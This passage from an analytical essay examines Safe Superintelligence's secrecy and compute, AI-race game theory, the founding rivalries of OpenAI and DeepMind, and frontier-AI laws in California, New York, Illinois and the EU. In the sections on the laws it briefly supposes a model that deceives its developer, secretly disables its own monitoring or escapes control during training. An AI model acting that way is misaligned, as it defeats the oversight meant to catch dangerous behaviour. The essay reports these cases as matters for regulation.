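That is still enough for serious work. At the computing power per gigawatt that OpenAI had in 2025, 0.29 gigawatts would match about 270,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Epoch says a million H100s would let a lab do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so SSI could probably do several. It could train a system that would have been the world's best a few years ago, and a much better method might make that system the best today.

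### Which surprises are plausible

SSI could quite plausibly reveal an unexpected new learning method. Small teams have done this before, large labs spend most of their research money on other projects, and secrecy works best at this stage. The method might also reach its full strength only when SSI moves to the new NVIDIA machines, so the company's results could go from unremarkable to excellent within a few months.

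SSI could also plausibly release a product suddenly if it limited the number of users. A launch on the scale of ChatGPT is much less likely. OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve around a billion people, and Anthropic says that demand for its models exceeds its compute. To compete with them for customers, SSI would have to take chips away from research and would lose the advantage that Sutskever described to Patel.

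A lasting lead that nobody can match is the least plausible outcome. SSI's method would have to outweigh a large deficit in compute and stay secret or prove hard to copy, while rivals improved their own methods with the help of AI researchers. Rapid self-improvement is the main way around these obstacles, but it would have to work on a much smaller computer than the leading labs have. Even a brief lead could be harmful. If a system is dangerous enough, four months may be enough time for an accident, and rivals who rush to copy it could add to the danger.

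A lasting lead would be more credible if independent testers compared SSI's method with ordinary training on computers of several sizes and found that its advantage kept growing. It would also be more credible if SSI secured gigawatts of capacity rather than a fraction of a gigawatt, or if it showed publicly what its system does and well-funded rivals failed for a year to reproduce it. It would be less credible if a large lab released a capable continual learner first, or if SSI had a computer ten times larger but had produced nothing worth showing to NVIDIA by the end of 2027.

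## How fear of a hidden rival changes what other labs do

Rival labs have to plan around SSI while only guessing at its progress. Even if SSI never leaps ahead, those guesses can lead them to change a release date as easily as facts would.

### How a guess can tip a decision

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A frontier lab has a finished model and could delay its release by three months for more safety testing. Its leaders value the extra testing at 2 units, and they would lose 10 units if a rival overtook them in the meantime. They give a probability v that one of the rivals they can see will do so, and a probability h that a hidden rival will. If the two chances are independent, the formula is:

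expected cost of waiting = 10 × [1 − (1 − v)(1 − h)]

The lab waits if this cost is below 2.

| Visible rivals (v) | Hidden rival (h) | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5.00 | Release now |
| 50% | 5% | 5.25 | Release now |
| 10% | 0% | 1.00 | Wait |
| 10% | 15% | 2.35 | Release now |

If visible rivals have an even chance of overtaking the lab, it rushes whether or not it fears a hidden one. If their chance is only 10 per cent, the lab waits unless h is above about 11 per cent. So a hidden contender matters most when the visible labs are ready to slow down. They were closer to that point in late 2026 than before, since OpenAI had paused some of its training and the heads of leading labs were talking about pacing.

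But 15 per cent is a very high estimate for SSI over three months, given how much less compute it has than the leaders. If the lab puts h at 2 per cent, SSI changes its decision only when v is between about 18 and 20 per cent, so a realistic fear of SSI would change very few decisions by itself.

Secrecy doesn't automatically raise h either. Suppose an executive thinks SSI is equally likely to have nothing or to have a 30 per cent chance of overtaking her lab. Her expected loss is the same as if she knew the chance was 15 per cent. Not knowing makes her hurry only if she plans for the worst case instead of the average one, or if the secrecy makes her suspect that SSI has something to hide.

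*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one competitor races, its opponents become more likely to race too. In the example, a second lab that had never worried about SSI might see the first release early and raise its v from 10 to 25 per cent. Its expected loss from waiting would then be 2.5, so it would also release early. The paper cautions that only the ordering of the payoffs in its examples matters, and the same is true here. The example also assumes that losing to SSI would be as bad as losing to any other lab, which a lab that trusted Sutskever might dispute.

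### What theory says about secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other. In the paper's model, each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

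A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. When μ is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

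| μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In a race between two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 2, a leading team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows only its own capability, because it is probably ahead. If it can see a rival at 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1 to stay in front. If it sees that the rival is at only 0.5, it can choose total safety. Knowing a rival's capability therefore lowers safety when the race is close and raises it when the gap is wide. In this model the first effect usually outweighs the second, except when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

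This would justify SSI's secrecy if SSI were close to the frontier. But its budget suggests it is well behind, in which case the leading labs would have less reason to hurry if they could see how far behind it is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the result depends on luck. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors, who modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology, gave the weaker side a chance as well:

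chance that A wins = exp(m × A's score) ÷ [exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score)]

Here exp is the exponential function and m, the decisiveness of the race, is how strongly a lead in score determines the winner. At m = 0, both sides have an even chance. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and over 99 per cent at m = 50.

They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case they plotted, the switch came at m = 6. In a less decisive race, two states that learn they are evenly matched have little reason to cut corners, because a small gain in speed hardly improves their odds of winning. As decisiveness falls, states that know each other's capabilities become careful much faster than states that don't.

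Decisiveness is how likely the lab with a slightly better score is to win, regardless of the size of the prize. It could be low even though superintelligence may be an enormous prize. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect low decisiveness where researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and higher decisiveness where a technology builds on an existing one. SSI's work in 2025 was clearly a search through many ideas. By this reasoning, SSI would have made the race a little safer by letting other labs see how far it had got.

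The answer could change if SSI found a method that anyone with enough chips could scale up. Work on the atomic bomb followed that course. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing on fission in open journals. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it quickly. If SSI confirms on its larger computer that its method works, disclosure may become more dangerous just as rivals want it more.

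Neither model fits SSI closely. In every case they compare, competitors are equally well informed, whereas SSI can study its rivals' released models and they cannot study its work. The models also assume that everyone knows the range in which a rival's capability must lie. SSI's range is uncertain, since it could have anything from a failed idea to a much better way of learning. Armstrong and his co-authors also remark in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree to go slower. That seems a serious drawback when labs are trying to make such agreements.

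The history that Emery-Xu and his co-authors review suggests that a secretive competitor's boasts also matter. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had built 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. South Africa, by contrast, tried to hide its nuclear programme altogether. It had six weapons by 1990 but did not set off a race, partly because outsiders never realised how far the programme had advanced.

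SSI is more like Khrushchev than like South Africa in this respect. It announces its goal and advertises its secrecy, so rivals have reason to worry but can't find out whether the worry is justified. Unlike Khrushchev, who knew he was bluffing, Sutskever has openly admitted that he lacked a method.

### How fear of DeepMind helped create OpenAI

Sutskever has himself been among those who feared a rival lab. *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, begins with a message that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, the London lab led by Demis Hassabis.

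A rumour about DeepMind led OpenAI to raise salaries within a day of its launch. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day "to try to kill it". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had added $100,000 to salaries of $175,000 the day after the launch.

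Musk's fear grew over the winter. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is the same worst-case reasoning that makes secrecy dangerous in the two-probabilities example. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to offer recruits more money.

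Sutskever also used guesses about rivals to argue for more resources. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published in a dispute with Musk, he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs. He thought DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. He asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He suggested it might be another reason to change course, and Brockman agreed that OpenAI should add a profit-making company.

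In a later email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but warned that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him do the same. Musk left in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He founded xAI in March 2023. Fear of DeepMind had thus contributed to the creation of both OpenAI and xAI.

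DeepMind was more visible than SSI is, though. Musk called its progress obvious, but he and the others could not see how much computing power it had or what its leaders would do if they won. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. One reader of the archive replied that a man like Musk would probably have found some other reason to start his own lab, which is quite plausible. Both sides released these emails to win a lawsuit, so the emails may overstate some motives and leave out others.

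The emails show people spending more and hurrying because of a rival they partly had to guess about, but they don't show anyone skipping a safety test for that reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so a lab that hurries out of fear may hide more of its work and frighten other labs.

### DeepSeek and the effect of a real surprise

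The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American labs on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later, NVIDIA lost about $590 billion in market value in one day.

Altman responded on 27 January, posting that R1 was impressive, that having a new competitor was invigorating, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Leaders of AI companies rarely admit so plainly that a rival has changed their schedule. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but it had announced in December that the model was due by the end of January, so the launch does not prove that DeepSeek made OpenAI faster. Within days, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in which he argued that DeepSeek's progress made American chip export controls more important.

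President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and said the industry needed to focus on competing to win. In February, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices. These responses were meant to help American companies win or to restrict a Chinese one, and neither included a request for American labs to take more time over safety.

DeepSeek had not been especially secretive. In December 2024 it had published a technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, but most people outside the field ignored it and reacted only when they could use the product and compare it with OpenAI's. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Americans already knew of a Soviet satellite programme, but President Eisenhower prioritised the delayed US programme only after the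 launch.

Both cases suggest that SSI would make rivals hurry most when it showed something impressive, and much less during the years of silence before that. A long silence could make the rush worse, since other labs would have had no time to adjust. SSI might reduce the shock by releasing results gradually, but each result could set off a smaller rush.

### OpenAI's request to investors

The clearest sign that a rival has taken SSI seriously came in autumn 2024. While raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024). The five were SSI, Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses. The request was not legally binding. The report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI and SSI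 declined to comment. Clark, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, separately cited two people with direct knowledge of a request that included SSI.

Altman later gave a narrower account under oath in connection with Musk's lawsuit. According to The American Bazaar, he denied that OpenAI had broadly prohibited its investors from backing rivals. But he said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information had been told they would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could ask all its investors not to back rivals and penalise only some of those who refused.

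SSI was less than four months old at the time. OpenAI evidently saw it as a competitor, but probably for funding rather than in a race to superintelligence. Perplexity and Glean were on the same list, and nobody expected either to build a superintelligence in secret. If OpenAI had feared a surprise from SSI, one would expect some sign that it had treated SSI differently from Glean, which sells office search software.

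The request also did little visible damage to SSI, whose next funding round was about twice as large as its first. By February 2026, investors had generally become more willing to fund direct competitors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that month that Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI since 2021 and one of SSI's first investors, was expected to invest in Anthropic.

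Meta's attempt to buy SSI in 2025, probably for its researchers, is no better evidence of fear.

### What rivals have said about SSI

No leader of a rival lab appears to have publicly given SSI as a reason to speed up or to be more careful, though this finding is tentative because a passing remark on a podcast would be easy to miss. There are many public examples of the same leaders talking about visible rivals or China, although nobody seems to have counted how often they mention each competitor. Altman responded to DeepSeek by name within a week, and Anthropic has publicly accused MiniMax of copying from Claude.

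The simplest explanation for other lab leaders' silence about SSI is that they rarely think about it. Their customers can quickly switch to a better model, which is a more urgent worry than a small company with nothing for sale. But even leaders who did worry about SSI would have reasons to keep quiet. Calling it a threat would promote it to the investors and researchers they want for their own labs, and they would have no evidence for the claim. Naming China as a rival is more useful because it can persuade a government to provide power, chips or lighter rules.

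The DeepMind emails show how much people can conceal by staying silent in public. In November 2015, six months after Altman wrote about beating Google, Brockman told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". The public learned of Musk's extreme mental stress only when his emails came out in the lawsuit, more than eight years after he wrote them.

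Rival leaders' silence is weak evidence that they don't fear SSI. An observer might start with a 20 per cent chance that at least one rival's leader seriously fears SSI, and a 30 per cent chance that such a leader would have said so in public by now. If only a leader with that fear would express it, the silence lowers the observer's estimate only to about 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.7 ÷ [0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8]).

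Labs' actions would be better evidence than their words, but they are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came a few weeks after the August rumours about SSI, and OpenAI did not single out SSI when it explained the pause. If its leaders had expected SSI to overtake them that autumn, they would have found the pause much harder to accept. But they may have thought the risk from their own models was too serious to continue, regardless of what SSI was doing.

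## What governments can see and require

Rival labs can only guess how far SSI has got, but a government can order a company to disclose its progress. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The duties in these laws apply only under certain conditions. The most demanding ones depend on revenue or on the release of a model, and SSI appears to have earned no revenue and released no model.

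### California's two classes of developer

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, matters most because SSI has one of its two offices in the state. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other major changes. A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any companies that control it or that it controls.

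Outsiders don't know whether SSI has trained a model of that size, but it could afford to. If an NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the training would take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of the money SSI has raised. FutureSearch's power forecast implies that SSI will have the equivalent of 270,000 H100s at the end of 2028. With that many, it could finish in 11 days.

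SSI almost certainly falls below the revenue threshold. It has no product, and money from investors is not revenue. Even if the whole $8 billion earned 4 per cent interest, that would be only $320 million a year. An investor's revenue counts only if that investor controls SSI. A minority stake would not normally give an investor control, though SSI has not published its shareholders' rights. If Sutskever had sold the company to Meta in 2025, Meta's revenue would have made SSI a large developer as soon as it began training a frontier model.

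Even a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The rules also cover unreleased models. If SSI had a hidden model above the compute threshold and caught it secretly disabling its own monitoring, it would probably have to tell the state, though the public would see at most an anonymised summary.

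The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. This rule could conceivably apply to SSI's promise that its safety will always remain ahead. But the promise describes an intention, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a case would be hard to win unless SSI's leaders knew that safety had fallen behind.

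When a smaller developer releases a frontier model, it has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A California Legislature committee analysis calls this a "less stringent" report. Only a large developer has to add its assessments of catastrophic risk, so SSI could release a superintelligence under this law without publishing one.

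The state would learn the most about SSI's research from duties that also apply only to large developers. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models, and every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from that use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to the bill included ending public disclosure for internal models and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

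Even the duties that SSI may have are hard to enforce. The penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers only large developers. The state could not use it to fine a smaller developer that broke the law by hiding an incident. SB 53 also creates no register of frontier developers, so California may not know whether SSI is one.

SSI's plans could also be hard to fit into the law's definitions. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If people close to Sutskever were secretly testing an SSI model in August, as was rumoured, that would probably not count as deployment. A system that learns on the job is harder to classify, because an employer would be using it but SSI could argue that the main purpose was to develop it. If the system's weights changed every day,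 somebody would also have to decide when it had become a "substantially modified version" that needed a new report.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law uses the same two thresholds from January 2027. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SSI has no known office there, but it might rent computing in the state or release a model to New York residents.

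New York nearly had a law that fitted SSI better. The original bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). On the estimate above, SSI would cross both thresholds with a single training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, but it is unclear whether the department could use it to extend the heavier duties to a company without revenue.

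Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only large developers need an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the final law, gives auditors access to whatever they reasonably need, but lets a developer forbid them to copy material or take notes and require them to work on its premises. These terms would suit SSI because they would let an outsider check its safety work while protecting its idea.

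The Illinois law's whistleblower rules don't depend on revenue, and they may be its most useful part for overseeing a secretive lab. A frontier developer may not silence or punish an employee responsible for managing safety risks who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the law applied to SSI, the company's confidentiality agreements could not override this protection. But in a company of about 50 people, only a few may hold such jobs, and their colleagues could easily guess who had made a report.

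Because the state laws use the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties would also take effect late. If SSI released its first product in February 2028 and earned $10 billion from it that year, it would become a large developer only in January 2029. Illinois would then give it 90 days before it had to hire an auditor, about fourteen months after the product went on sale.

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no revenue threshold. It covers any company, European or not, that places a general-purpose model on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. After that, the provider must document the model. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report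 serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that they will reach it. A company that plans a European launch may therefore have to notify the Commission before it releases anything. The maximum fine for providers is 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company without sales could still be fined up to €15 million. SSI would face much stricter rules in the EU than in California from its first day of sales, but it could avoid the EU rules by not launching there.

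| Law and trigger | Main duties | Does SSI appear to fall under it? | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: more than 10^26 training operations | Report incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; publish basic facts on release | Only if it has trained or begun a model of that size | How much compute SSI has used for one model |
| California SB 53: the same, plus revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; send the state summaries on internal use | No | Whether any large company controls SSI |
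| New York RAISE Act: the same thresholds, for models with a link to the state | Report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also publish a framework and register | Probably not | Where SSI trains its models and where it would release them |
| Illinois SB 315: the same thresholds | Report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers; large developers also hire an auditor every year | Not for audits; the rest depends on compute and perhaps on a link to the state | Compute used, and any activity in Illinois |
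| EU AI Act: placing a model on the European market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for the largest models, also test them, reduce risks and report incidents | Not while its models remain in research | Whether SSI plans a European launch |

### Why lawmakers used revenue, and what else they could use

Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to track the frontier while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind it. If a framework, regular assessments and an audit required five full-time employees, they would take up a tenth of SSI's staff but a tiny share of OpenAI's. A fixed computing threshold also catches more small firms as computing gets cheaper. At a tenth of today's price, the training run above would cost only $14 million. Revenue also roughly indicates how many people use a company's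 models, and so how many a faulty model could harm.

Revenue is almost useless for judging a company like SSI, which has billions of dollars and no users. Rules that apply only after a model is released would come too late if someone stole an unreleased model's weights or the model escaped control during training. California's legislature partly foresaw this problem, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

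The gap also applies to most other neolabs, which have nothing on sale either, but most have much less money than SSI. If The Economist's count, which Singh cites, includes SSI, the other 28 labs have raised about $540 million each on average, so lawmakers could extend the rules to SSI without burdening many of them.

California has a chance to do this soon. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, its Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the law's definitions. The department is supposed to ensure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies, and SSI is plainly well-resourced. It also has to prefer simple tests that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify.

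The state could drop the revenue test and rely on compute alone, which chip suppliers and cloud companies could help verify. But Sutskever hopes to build a system that learns from far less experience than today's models. If his method worked well enough, SSI might build something extremely capable with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a compute threshold would not cover it.

Another option is to regulate companies by how much they spend on AI research, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, SSI would probably exceed it now, because its funding could cover more than $2 billion a year for three years. This approach would work even if no single model were very large. But a company could try to label research spending as something else, and outsiders can't see a private company's accounts.

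The money a company has raised would be easier to check, because founders and investors usually announce it. California could keep the revenue test but also count a company as large if it has raised more than, say, $2 billion. That would include SSI and exclude most neolabs. The legislature would still have to change the definition of a frontier developer to cover companies building an efficient learner, because the size test applies only to companies that meet the compute threshold.

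### Sutskever's signature on *Pacing the Frontier*

Sutskever has asked for government action. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Sutskever signed as chief executive of SSI, alongside Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

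He also commented in a personal capacity, writing that future AI would be extraordinarily powerful and would require "unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". He added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

His signature is fairly good evidence that he would accept some outside limits on SSI. He also gave up little by signing, since the tools don't exist yet and the statement binds nobody. In the same month, SSI announced that it would increase its computing tenfold. The two may be consistent, because the signatories argued that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. But SSI's founders had claimed that their company was insulated from short-term commercial pressure. If that is true, SSI is better able than other companies to slow down first.

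Pacing would also require information that SSI doesn't share, because labs that agree to slow down together need to know that none of them is secretly continuing. OpenAI wants shared standards to "accommodate different technical approaches" and thinks the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Someone would have to examine SSI's system to confirm that it meets such a threshold, because a test score would not be enough. OpenAI also proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which would restrict the only product SSI intends to make.

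### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies to examine systems before release, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for other labs. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Musk's post did not commit his own lab to anything.

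SSI does not appear to have joined. Embedded evaluators would suit it better than most safety measures, because they can study a system that may not be released for years. They would also pose a greater risk to SSI than to a company with thousands of staff and many products, since one leak could give away its whole advantage. Drawing on the Illinois terms for auditors, SSI could reduce that risk by letting two or three evaluators work at its office and see its test results, but take no notes home.

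On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a more general promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos and others attended but didn't sign. The article doesn't list every guest or mention Sutskever, who may have declined to sign or may not have been invited.

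The accord fits SSI better than the state laws do in one way, because its commitments don't depend on revenue and most of them could begin before a release. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes passages in which companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". The companies also promise to have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. But nobody can enforce the accord, even against the companies that signed it.

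The accord may still affect companies that did not sign it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for non-signatories. If an accident at SSI led to a lawsuit, the victims' lawyers might argue that a careful lab would have had an outside auditor. NVIDIA could also make SSI's access to chips or money conditional on similar controls, but neither company has said that such conditions exist.

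The federal government's other measures have not closed the gap. A June 2026 order set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order gives officials no obvious occasion to examine a lab that releases nothing. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

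It isn't clear whether any government has publicly commented on SSI by name. The three state laws don't mention it, and neither does the Hindustan Times' account of the White House meeting. An official might still have mentioned the company in a hearing or letter that attracted no attention. As Arnold & Porter explain, an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence of every kind, so its appearance in federal documents is not evidence of interest in SSI.

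### Would a state sabotage a hidden lab?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government would probably sabotage a foreign lab it thought was close to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang later took charge of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which Daniel Gross joined after leaving SSI.

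"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state could lose in two ways. A rival that controlled a superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, and a rival that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Because waiting would be dangerous in either case and large AI projects are easy to damage, a state would have reason to sabotage a rival's project. It could begin with spying, then have hackers or insiders spoil a training run, and attack the data centre as a last resort. If every state expected this, the paper argues, none would try to win alone. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

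The nuclear comparison is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM would require a state to strike first, based on an estimate of somebody else's research. AI also improves gradually, so states may not agree on when a project becomes intolerable. A state might not dare to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. If the researchers kept copies of their code, sabotage might delay them by only a few months. Supporters can reply that quiet sabotage carries less risk of war, and that a state could repeat it.

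The most relevant objection for SSI is what the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called an observability problem in 2025. States have to notice a dangerous project in time and avoid attacking a harmless one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a spy agency watches 29 labs, one of which is close to superintelligence. If the agency has a 90 per cent chance of suspecting that lab and a 10 per cent chance of suspecting each of the others, it will suspect 0.9 + 28 × 0.1 = 3.7 labs on average, and only about a quarter of its suspicions will be correct. Even a good agency could therefore sabotage mostly the wrong labs.

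Foreign governments would find SSI especially hard to judge. Spies can look for large data centres, but SSI's computers will probably draw only a fraction of a gigawatt, and its main advantage may be an idea that a few dozen people know. A foreign government would gain more by recruiting one of those people or hacking a laptop than by attacking a building. It would probably worry about OpenAI and Anthropic first, since their resources are much larger and easier to see. A physical attack on SSI is therefore unlikely for now, but spying is quite plausible.

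A secretive private lab also weakens deterrence between governments. Deterrence under MAIM depends on a state being able to hold back its own developers when threatened with sabotage. American officials could hardly promise China that SSI was not close to superintelligence if they didn't know themselves, and under current law SSI may have no duty to tell them. Confidential reports to the US government would let officials restrain SSI or vouch for it, but a foreign government that learned of the arrangement might mistake SSI for a secret American state project.
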